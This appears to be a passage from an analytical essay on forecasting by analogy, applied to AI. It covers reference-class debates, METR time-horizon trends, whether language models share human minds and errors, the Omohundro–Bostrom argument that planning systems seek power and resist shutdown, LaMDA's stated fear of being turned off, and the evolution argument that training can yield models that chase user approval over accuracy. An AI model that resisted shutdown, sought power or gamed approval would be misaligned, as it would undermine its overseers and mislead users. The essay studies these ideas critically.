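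Green and Armstrong used eight conflicts. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which reports a companion study, mentions a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria and a dispute between football players and their managers. It also gives the figures for chance and students.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Students without a method | 29% |
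| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, for experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Experts who relied on their own judgment did hardly better than chance, so a rise to 46 per cent is a large improvement. The 60 per cent is harder to interpret, because it comes only from experts who had relevant experience. They may have known more already, or the conflicts they could match to past cases may have been easier to predict. Many experts made forecasts, but they covered only eight conflicts, so one conflict with several obvious precedents could have raised the average noticeably.

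*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, compared structured analogies with role playing, in which people act out the parties to the dispute. Forecasts from analogies were right 45 per cent of the time, and those from role playing 62 per cent. This may be because role players face some of the same pressures as the real parties, and so reproduce part of the process that leads to the decision. An expert who remembers an old strike can draw only on its outcome, and the pressures in that case may have been different.

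Later evidence on analogies varies in quality. *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that found structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40 per cent across ten comparisons, but the reviewers, Armstrong and Green, had proposed the method themselves. Litsiou and colleagues ran their own test, in which business students read a disguised description of a real space mission and chose one of five ranges for the share of its goals it had achieved. Without a method, 22.64 per cent chose the correct range, compared with 27.27 per cent with a simplified version of structured analogies.

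Those percentages match 12 right answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44. If those were the counts, the number of correct answers didn't change, and the score rose because fewer students came back for the second session. Both results are close to the 20 per cent that guessing would give. Groups of students who discussed their analogies over a long evening did better, with 57.14 per cent correct, but that matches four correct groups out of seven, and the students had seen the question before. Green and Armstrong had found that working together didn't help.

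### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Strikes and the cost of a tram are easier to predict than something that has never happened. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether the outside view can help predict unprecedented events.

Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered Yudkowsky's claim that there is no outside view of when advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky thought the method needs cases that are almost interchangeable, like repeated draws from one distribution. He said the reference class was obvious in Kahneman's story, but that someone who already has an answer in mind will choose a class that supports it. Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had not set so strict a condition. Simple statistical models often beat expert intuition even when they are plainly too simple, so he expected a crude outside view to improve on most inside views. He suggested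 collecting predictions of events that people had called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky questioned why Hanson would choose that reference class over an arbitrary one.

Hanson had proposed a more substantial class of past cases by the time he and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length in 2008. He saw history as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by sudden jumps to a faster rate.

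| Period | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years |
| Industry | 15 years, after a slower start |

The three jumps shortened the doubling time by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. Dividing 15 years by each factor gives an economy that doubles in about five weeks, three weeks or three months. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson himself forecast a doubling time of one to two weeks for the next period.

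We can test this class by asking whether it would have worked before. A forecaster in 1700 who knew about the first two jumps would have divided 860 years by 150 and by 270, and expected the economy to double every three to six years. It now doubles about every 15 years, so the forecast would have been roughly three to five times too fast, but still much closer than a forecast of no change. One success is weak support, and the table's doubling times measure brain size in the first row, population in the next two and the economy in the last.

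Yudkowsky called the whole exercise "reference class tennis", because each side can return the other's class with one of its own.

| Reference class | Past members | What it predicts about self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies, such as those in the Book of Daniel | Nothing much will happen |
| Jumps in the rate of growth (Hanson) | Humans, farming, industry | The whole economy will speed up |
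| Changes in what does the designing (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life, the start of human design | Forecasts based on the past will be far too cautious |

All three classes contain real cases, and self-improving AI resembles each class in some way. The problem is the same as with counting likenesses, but here people disagree about which cases to count. Yudkowsky said he would rather give up analogy in this case and reason about causes, even if that gave him only weak and vague predictions.

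Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argues that every comparison leaves out some details, and that whether a shared feature is superficial depends on the question. A hammer's colour and texture don't affect how hard it hits, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. He thinks research on innovation and economic growth shows which features matter for the arrival of machine minds, and that the earlier jumps are similar in those features. Yudkowsky prefers to describe the jumps in terms of "optimization", and Hanson asks what record of success that idea has.

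Hanson is right that Yudkowsky needs evidence for his causal story too. But the experiments that favour the outside view concern essays and other tasks that people have done many times. They show that past results predict better than a plan when the past cases and the new one are of the same kind, but not that farming and AI are of the same kind. To establish that, Hanson has to show that whatever made growth jump in the past would also act through AI. *Taboo “Outside View”*, a later essay, makes the related complaint that people now apply the term to many loose kinds of reasoning, which then gain credibility from the good reputation of reference class forecasting.

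### "AI is different"

Some critics complain that people who expect AI to be very dangerous or to change everything quickly dismiss every precedent by saying that AI is different. When told that new technologies usually spread slowly, these people reply that a superintelligent system would find a way around the delays. They discount past failed predictions of catastrophe because none involved superintelligence. The critics say that nobody can test the claim that AI is different, because the future system is described so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way suits the argument. They add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives to study, so we should have little confidence in deductions about a system that doesn't exist.

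One reply is that the use of a precedent also needs justification. Electricity and television didn't take over all mental work, but nobody had described how they could. AI systems already write, program and answer questions, so there is at least a mechanism to discuss. People who give this reply can still accept that earlier technologies are a fair guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI.

The idea of a critical difference helps to separate good uses of "AI is different" from bad ones. Someone who rejects a precedent should say what the old outcome depended on and how AI changes it. For example, factories were slow to adopt electric motors partly because they had to rearrange their machines. Software that runs on computers a firm already owns doesn't need new buildings, so that part of the delay may not recur. We can check this claim by watching how quickly firms adopt the software. The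 claim that AI "will be intelligent enough to solve the problem" is too vague to check until someone says which problem and how.

### Earlier technologies or a measured trend?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast AI's effects from the history of earlier technologies. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too. They assume that organisations, laws and habits will keep changing at roughly their old speed, however fast the technology improves.

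METR, an organisation that tests AI models, produced the most widely used trend. It gives models tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

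Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when its successors will reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. That takes 3.3 doublings, which would take about 21 months at the slower rate and about 10 at the faster one. Both rates come from the same data but use different starting dates, so choosing a starting date works like choosing a reference class. Someone who prefers the faster, more recent rate is claiming that whatever drives progress changed in 2024 and has stayed changed.

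Any such extrapolation assumes that money, computing power and new ideas will keep arriving fast enough to sustain the trend. It also assumes that longer tasks differ from shorter ones only in length. METR can't yet check this second assumption well, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly predict adoption, while METR measures what models can do in a test. Models could manage month-long tasks soon while hospitals and courts take decades to reorganise around them. The forecasts would conflict directly if models could do the reorganising, because the speed of adoption would then depend on what models can do.

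### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked specialists and "superforecasters" about the next few years of AI. Superforecasters have an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. Three of the questions were about how well the best models would do on standard tests by 2025, and another was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

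| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, and the people with the better general record did worse. The four failures aren't independent, since the same improvements in language models led to all of them. But the results suggest that skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to a field where the pace of progress has changed.

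The institute reported in 2026 that recent results on such tests suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives this century. The survey defined it as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The underestimates of test scores are a reason to move those dates earlier, but how much earlier depends on whether the skills of a good lawyer or manager improve by the same process that raised the scores.

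## What can human minds tell us about AI systems?

People also use a single familiar case, the human mind, to predict what AI systems will be like. They expect a machine that writes like a person to make the same mistakes as a person, and perhaps to have the same wants and feelings. Philosophers have long studied a simpler inference of this kind, in which each of us concludes that other people have minds.

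### Mill's argument for other minds

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the argument in 1865. Suppose Anna burns her hand, feels pain and cries out. She can observe all three stages in herself. When Tom burns his hand, she sees the burn and hears the cry but can't observe his pain. She knows that in her own case the burn leads to the cry only through the pain, so she concludes that Tom feels pain too.

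Mill compared this with Newton's discovery that the force holding the planets in their orbits also makes apples fall. Newton had to prove only that this force was enough to explain the planets' motion, not that no other force could move them. Likewise, Anna doesn't need a second explanation for Tom's cry if the one she knows from her own case is enough.

Mill's argument that other people have minds is a causal analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, he relied on two likenesses. Other people have bodies like his, which he knew to be "the antecedent condition of feelings", and they behave in ways that he knew feelings cause. A waxwork of someone may look more like them than another person does, but it has no nerves and doesn't cry out when damaged. *A defense of mill on other minds* (2003) argues that Mill found the inference strong because he took behaviour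 and feeling to be connected, not merely correlated.

The two likenesses differ in strength as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Alec Hyslop's warning that similar effects can have different causes, so Tom's cry might have a purely physical cause. Hyslop prefers to reason from cause to effect. If a certain state of the nervous system produces pain in Anna, a similar state should produce pain in Tom. On this version, Tom's body gives Anna better evidence of his pain than his cry does.

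### An argument from one case

Anna has observed only one mind, and critics say nobody can generalise from one case to billions. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who imagines someone coming across a radio for the first time. This person would be wrong to conclude that all hard rectangular objects make noise.

Benham replies that one case can be enough if the things hardly vary. A chemist can learn about gold in general from an experiment on a single lump. But we know that lumps of gold hardly vary because we know they consist of the same kind of atom, and that the atoms determine how gold behaves. Similarly, someone who opened up the radio and then found a second box with the same circuits could reasonably expect the second box to make noise.

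Anna knows that her feelings depend on something about her, but not what. They might depend on her nerve cells, on how her brain is organised or on having a living body to look after. Tom has all of these, so she can infer that he has feelings too without knowing which of them matters. The less a target has in common with a human being, the more she needs to know about what feelings depend on.

| | Another person | Dog | Octopus | Language model |
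|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living body | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brain organised like ours | Yes | Largely | No | No |
| Talks about its feelings | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A language model resembles us in the last row, which in people is an effect of feeling, but in none of the rows that might be causes of feeling. The argument therefore extends more easily to a dog than to a language model, even though the dog can't talk.

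Some philosophers argue without the analogy that minds are the best explanation of how other people behave. David Chalmers thinks this is as good a solution to the problem of other minds as we are likely to get. The argument also covers animals that behave quite differently from us. Its defenders compare the explanation that other people have minds with far-fetched alternatives, such as God controlling them like puppets. A language model's talk has a much more ordinary alternative explanation, which is that the model learned from what people wrote.

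### How a language model could come to resemble us

Developers train a language model by giving it a passage of text and having it assign a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions and, in recent systems, to solve problems whose answers they can check.

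A language model can acquire human features by copying them, because human thinking shapes what people write and that writing shapes the model. If people often make a certain bad inference in print, a model that predicts their sentences well will tend to make it too. Similarly, a camera that records three colours shares a limit with our eyes because it was designed to suit them.

Copying human writing passes on to a model only what leaves a trace in the text. Someone who writes "I'm exhausted" at the end of a long letter may have aching muscles, but a model can learn when people write this sentence without acquiring anything that aches.

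A model can also resemble us because it faces the same task. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from birds. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which are related to them but depend much less on stored seeds. Similarly, a machine that has to reach conclusions from incomplete information may take some of the shortcuts we take, even if it wasn't trained on human writing. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, arrived at many of the openings human players use.

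Neither copying nor a shared task gives the model our evolved body, with its hunger, injuries and hormones. If a human feature depends on these, its presence in humans gives us no reason to expect it in a language model.

### Human-like errors

People reason less accurately when logic and belief conflict. Suppose all students read, and some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because those readers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway because its conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form with the conclusion that some students are professors. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

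In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and five language models three kinds of problem. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

1. In the easiest task, the participants completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", choosing between what follows logically and what is actually true.
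2. In the second, they judged whether arguments like the one about students were valid.
3. The third was a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false.

The right answer to the puzzle is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and each of the four cards shows a person's drink or age. They then check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

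People and models both did well on the easy sentences, and belief did not significantly affect their accuracy. On the arguments, people and all five models were more accurate when belief agreed with logic. On the card puzzle, realistic rules clearly helped people and three of the models, but the effect was weaker and less certain in the other two.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that people and the models tended to get the same arguments wrong, even among arguments of the same type. This is better evidence of a real likeness than similar averages, which two different processes could easily produce. It doesn't show where the likeness came from. The models may have copied our bad arguments, or it may be hard for any learner with a lot of knowledge about the world to set that knowledge aside.

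Those models, which included GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, are now outdated. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 later models on arguments of the same kind. Twelve were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the intuitive one, but the size of the effect varied widely. The figures here are percentages of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers.

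| Model | Logic and intuition agree | They conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 35 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 54 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86 | 58 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99 | 98 | 1 |

The bias doesn't consistently shrink as models grow. GPT-OSS-20B shows almost none of it, though it has far fewer parameters than Llama 3.3 70B. A 2022 prediction that language models would share this human bias would have been right about most of them but badly wrong about some of the best.

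The near-perfect scores should be read with some caution, because a model that gets almost everything right has little room to show a bias. The 2022 models also showed no clear bias on the easy sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro might still show the bias on harder arguments.

Researchers still thought the problem worth a competition in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

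Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE, the content effect, measures how far believability sways the answers. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score. A content effect of 1 cuts the score by about 41 per cent, and one of 10 cuts it by about 71 per cent.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that uses a language model only to translate the sentences into logical formulas. A separate program then works out whether the conclusion follows. That program has no information about students or professors, so it can't favour a believable conclusion, though the translation could still go wrong. This approach leaves the original fault in place but stops most of its effect, like the second piece of glass that corrects a lens's colour blur.

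*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* also mentions a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who traced which parts of a model do the reasoning. They found mechanisms that follow the form of an argument regardless of its subject, but these are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. This fits a learner that can't set its knowledge aside, though it doesn't show that human brains fail in the same way. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the mechanisms behind the bias in models as still poorly understood.

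### Errors that people don't make

Lampinen and colleagues looked for a bias that psychologists had already found in people. McCoy and colleagues point out that tests designed for humans can reveal only the faults a model shares with us, so they started from how the model was trained. They reasoned that a system that learned to predict Internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

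"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task was to decode a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving letters by 12 places is no harder than moving them by 13, but people on the Internet use 13 over a hundred times as often. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

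| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Likely version | Unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put words in reverse order | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Write a message in cipher | The original message | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

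Good prediction can lead to bad decoding. Suppose the letters of a coded word favour the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common at that point in a sentence. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. Choosing the likelier word would be sensible for a smudged word in an old letter, but it is a mistake when the task is to follow a rule exactly.

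McCoy and colleagues compare such errors with human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. They also mention the blind spot. In each case, knowing where a system came from lets us predict a fault we wouldn't guess from its current use. The human mind would have been a poor basis for predicting trouble with a shift of 12, because a person with a written alphabet can count 12 places as easily as 13.

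GPT-4 is now outdated too. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1, an early OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. o1 did much better than its predecessors on many of the tests, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was a more probable piece of text. It is unclear how much of this effect remains in the models of 2026, which have had far more training in reasoning. Many of them can also write and run a short program to shift the letters.

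The human-like and non-human errors may have the same source. A believable conclusion is usually a likely sentence, so a model that leans towards likely sentences will also lean towards believable conclusions. This looks like human bias when the model is given an argument about students, but unlike anything a person would do when it is given a cipher. If so, a model that resembles people in one case won't necessarily resemble them in the next.

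### Will AI systems want power?

The same question about causes arises for motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. A recurring argument among guests who were optimistic about human survival was that AI systems lack the drives evolution gave us because people design them. A common argument among the pessimists was that a superintelligent system could pursue goals that leave no place for humans.

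Koçak and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements over this risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned values. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and we can't tell whether an argument is sound from how many people make it. But the result gives us some reason to ask what causal mechanism each side has in mind.

The optimists explain the human desire for power by natural selection. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and status, and those who wanted power and got it often left more children, who inherited the desire. Nobody bred language models this way, so we have no reason to expect them to have inherited the same desire.

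The argument is sound so far, but it doesn't show that AI systems won't seek power at all, because they could develop that tendency in another way.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described one such route in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may try to acquire them as a means to its own. It may also resist being switched off, since it couldn't then finish its work. The mechanism is planning, so it would apply to anything that plans, whether or not it evolved.

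In a toy example of the argument, switching a system off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on lets it bring about any of nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour each of the ten outcomes, staying on is the better choice for nine goals out of ten. The weak point is the assumption that goals are spread evenly, because developers don't pick goals at random, and they try to train systems to accept being switched off. The argument also assumes that the system pursues a goal over a long period and that gaining power is among the options it considers.

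Chess programs illustrate both the argument and its limits. Although they never evolved and have no ambition, they capture pieces and take control of the centre of the board because this helps them win. But a chess program doesn't try to stop its owner from turning off the computer, because it evaluates only moves on the board.

Studying people can't settle whether AI systems would seek power, because humans have both an evolved taste for power and the ability to plan, and either could lead them to seek it. The two would produce different behavior. Someone with a taste for power may keep gathering it long after it stops being useful, while a charity director may raise money only because the charity needs it. An AI system that sought power through planning alone should stop seeking it when it didn't help with its task.

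An AI system could also come to seek power by copying people. Human writing is full of politicians, conquerors and ambitious employees, and a language model can produce what such a character would do next. If the system can also send messages or spend money, imitation might be enough to cause trouble. Anyone arguing that AI systems won't seek power therefore has to address planning and copying as well as evolution. But the history of human ambition can't establish that real systems plan or imitate in ways that lead to power-seeking, so anyone predicting it has to show this separately.

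### Reports of feeling

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, released conversations with a language model called LaMDA. Its output described a "very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine believed that LaMDA could feel. Google called his claims unfounded and dismissed him for breaking its rules on data security.

If a person described such a fear, we would normally take the description as good evidence that they felt it. In an essay for *Aeon*, reprinted by YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain why LaMDA's description isn't good evidence. A model's training text contains many descriptions of feelings and much information about which ones people find convincing, so we should expect the model to produce convincing descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem* and stress that it doesn't require any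 intention to deceive.

They compare such a model with animals. Biologists look for signs of pain such as these:

- An animal tends a wound until it heals.
- It gives up something it values in order to avoid harm, but only once the harm is severe enough.
- It avoids a place where it was hurt and prefers one where it received a painkiller.

Evidence of this kind helped persuade British lawmakers to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, meaning capable of feeling. Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that when researchers study an animal such as a mouse, they don't have to worry that it knows what humans find persuasive.

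Suppose animals of some kind would tend their wounds 80 per cent of the time if they felt pain and 10 per cent of the time if they didn't. Seeing one tend a wound then multiplies the odds that it feels pain by 8. Now suppose a language model would produce a plea like LaMDA's in 90 per cent of suitable conversations if it had feelings and in 88 per cent if it had none. The plea multiplies the odds that it has feelings by only about 1.02. As these invented figures illustrate, behaviour can be strong evidence of feeling in one case and almost worthless in another.

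The problem affects facial expressions as well as words. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient used to train doctors at Imperial College London. It registers how hard a doctor presses and makes a matching expression of pain. Its designers built in the expression without whatever produces it in people, so we can't learn from its face whether it feels anything.

A chatbot's denial that it is conscious is also unreliable evidence. In March 2026 someone asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, and it answered that it was not and had no inner life. Different training could have produced a yes. Someone who dismisses LaMDA's plea can't rely on Gemini's denial either. Because of the gaming problem, neither statement settles whether the model feels anything.

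Children also learn to talk about pain from other people, and we still believe them, but a child already has the pain when she learns the word. When she uses the word after a fall, an adult can see the graze. Researchers could make a similar check on a language model by altering something inside it and seeing whether its reports change to match. If the reports did, they would carry some information about the model's internal state, but this would not show that the model feels the state it reports.

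Researchers could also try to train a model on text that never mentions feelings. If the model began to describe feelings anyway, copying could not easily explain it. But human writing refers to feelings almost everywhere, often indirectly, so it would be hard to remove every trace and still have enough text to train on.

Birch has since also worried about what he calls the persistent interlocutor illusion, the impression that a chatbot is a lasting companion in the conversation. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* replies that this impression is probably here to stay, but that people can learn not to infer consciousness from it. For example, developers could encourage users to think of models as playing a role, and could have the models step out of character occasionally. In the terms used for other analogies, users could keep the conceptual use of the comparison with a person and give up the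 predictive one. The reply concedes that these measures might not be enough if the problem is as serious as Birch fears.

Andrews and Birch make an exception for a machine that copied an animal's brain neuron by neuron. Researchers tried something like this in 2014 with a nematode worm, and used the result to control a Lego robot. If a copy of a larger brain showed the same signs of pain as the original animal, Andrews and Birch would take the possibility of pain seriously. They don't think the change from carbon to silicon is enough to rule it out. In *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, Evers objects that they haven't adequately addressed this change or the differences between living and non-living things.

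An artificial copy of a human brain would share our kind of organisation but not our chemistry, and we can't tell from a single example of a feeling creature which of the two matters. Andrews and Birch hope to find more examples among animals. Feeling may have evolved separately in vertebrates, in the group that includes octopuses, and in the group that includes crabs and insects. If all three turned out to process information in the same distinctive way, that would be some evidence that feeling depends on it, and researchers could look for it in a machine. But all these animals are alive and have nerve cells, so comparing them can't show whether something without life or nerve cells could feel.

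## What can evolution and today's AI systems tell us about more advanced ones?

A language model and a human mind came about in different ways, so some writers compare AI training with natural selection rather than comparing the minds themselves. They argue that natural selection shows how training can go wrong. Others think this comparison is no longer needed, because researchers can now experiment on AI systems directly. Both groups are trying to predict the behaviour of systems more capable than any they can examine.

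### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the evolution argument in its current form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that helped their carriers reproduce.
2. It produced people who pursue other things, and who use contraception to have sex without reproducing.
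3. Developers train an AI system by favouring changes that improve its results.
4. Whatever separated human desires from reproduction is also at work in training.
5. So a trained system will pursue things its developers did not intend.

The fourth step needs a mechanism, and our taste for sugar suggests one. Our ancestors got energy from ripe fruit, which is sweet. Someone who simply enjoyed sweetness would have eaten the same fruit as someone who wanted energy, and would have had about as many children. Selection therefore could not favour the desire for energy over the desire for sweetness. The difference mattered only once people could make things like sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and provides no energy.

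Training might work in the same way. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine developers training a model to be a helpful assistant. Training happens to strengthen parts of the model that steer it towards cheerful replies from users and away from angry ones. If the model later became much more capable, it might find something that suited those parts better than a cheerful user. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the example of an AI that drugs people to make them express happiness. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares compares this to the invention of Oreos and Doritos. Enjoying tasty food led our ancestors to eat well, until people had the technology to make food that was tasty and unhealthy.

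The proposed mechanism is selection by results, which can't distinguish between two drives that produce the same behaviour during training, even if they would diverge later. It can even favour the wrong one. Suppose developers reward a model whenever users approve of its answer, and users approve of the accurate answer to 98 out of 100 training questions. A model that aims at approval can earn the reward every time, while one that aims at accuracy misses it twice. If users later ask harder questions, and approve of the accurate answer to only 60 out of 100, the model that aims at approval will give 40 inaccurate answers.

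In this example the developers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. A model could also come to pursue something different from what they rewarded. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out both gaps in humans, whose values differ from what their brains reward and from what would spread their genes. It predicts a much smaller gap between an AI system's values and its creators' values.

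Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", which is a much stronger claim than that a system's goals may drift. Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases their starting point as the claim that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want in other circumstances. That would make its wants hard to predict, but not necessarily harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also requires that very few of the drives training could produce would be good for people. The human case can't establish this, because it shows only one set of drives.

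The critical review adds that human tastes didn't drift very far. Ice cream is sweet and fatty, like the foods our ancestors needed, and nobody craves jet fuel. A commenter replied that we call ice cream normal only because people like it. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but the link between ice cream and ancestral food doesn't depend on that word.

### Genomes and networks

Critics have proposed several important differences between evolution and training. One is that natural selection changes genomes, while training changes the network that will do the work.

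The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to 2 bits of information, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit, so genes can't set the connections one by one. They set up a brain that learns most of what it knows after birth. In AI training, by contrast, an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of every connection in the network.

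*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably make adults, whatever their upbringing, want something as abstract as spreading their genes. Evolution's failure to produce such adults is therefore very weak evidence that developers will fail to give a network the goals they want. It would be better evidence if developers chose only the network's layout and learning settings and had no further influence on what it learned.

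A language model can also represent goals that a genome can't. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out that people took thousands of years to form the concept of genetic fitness, but today's models can define it on request. They can also describe what their developers want from them. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee they will act on it, just as a shoplifter may know that stealing is illegal and still steal.

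This difference removes one possible reason evolution failed, that genes could not specify the goal. But a network that can represent both "be helpful" and "seem helpful" might score equally well by pursuing either, so selecting by results could still produce the wrong goal.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also questions whether human desires have moved so far from reproduction. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, and there are now more than 8 billion of us. One commenter replied that we can measure how many children people have, and that they have far more than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and few men do. So the second step of the argument is true, although human desires still have a lot to do with reproduction.

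### How directly does training act?

Training also acts more directly than natural selection. The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each adjustable number w in the network, the procedure works out how the error E would change if w changed slightly. It then moves w in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, w goes down by 0.02. The procedure does this for billions of numbers at once and repeats it many times. In natural selection, by contrast, a useful mutation first has to appear, and it then spreads as its carriers have more surviving children than other people.

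Developers can also penalise a model for behaving badly. *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't select against a taste for ice cream because ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment.

For these reasons some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose a model's training text and what to reward. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* uses dogs as its example. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But according to the essay, dogs probably wouldn't be safe if they became superintelligent, because they might fill the world with ideal owners and no longer need us.

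Defenders of the evolution argument reply that breeders control only the traits they check. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but not for people. Similarly, people who bred pugs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A model may pass every test its developers run and still behave badly in ways they never thought to test.

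Critics answer that training tends to find simple patterns that fit the data, rather than choosing at random among all the networks that would pass the tests. This is partly why networks work on new examples. It is a good reply to anyone who only counts the bad networks that would pass. But the tendency towards simple patterns helps developers only if the simplest one that fits the data is the one they intended, and "say what users like" may be simpler than "say what is true".

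### Are modern humans a fresh training run?
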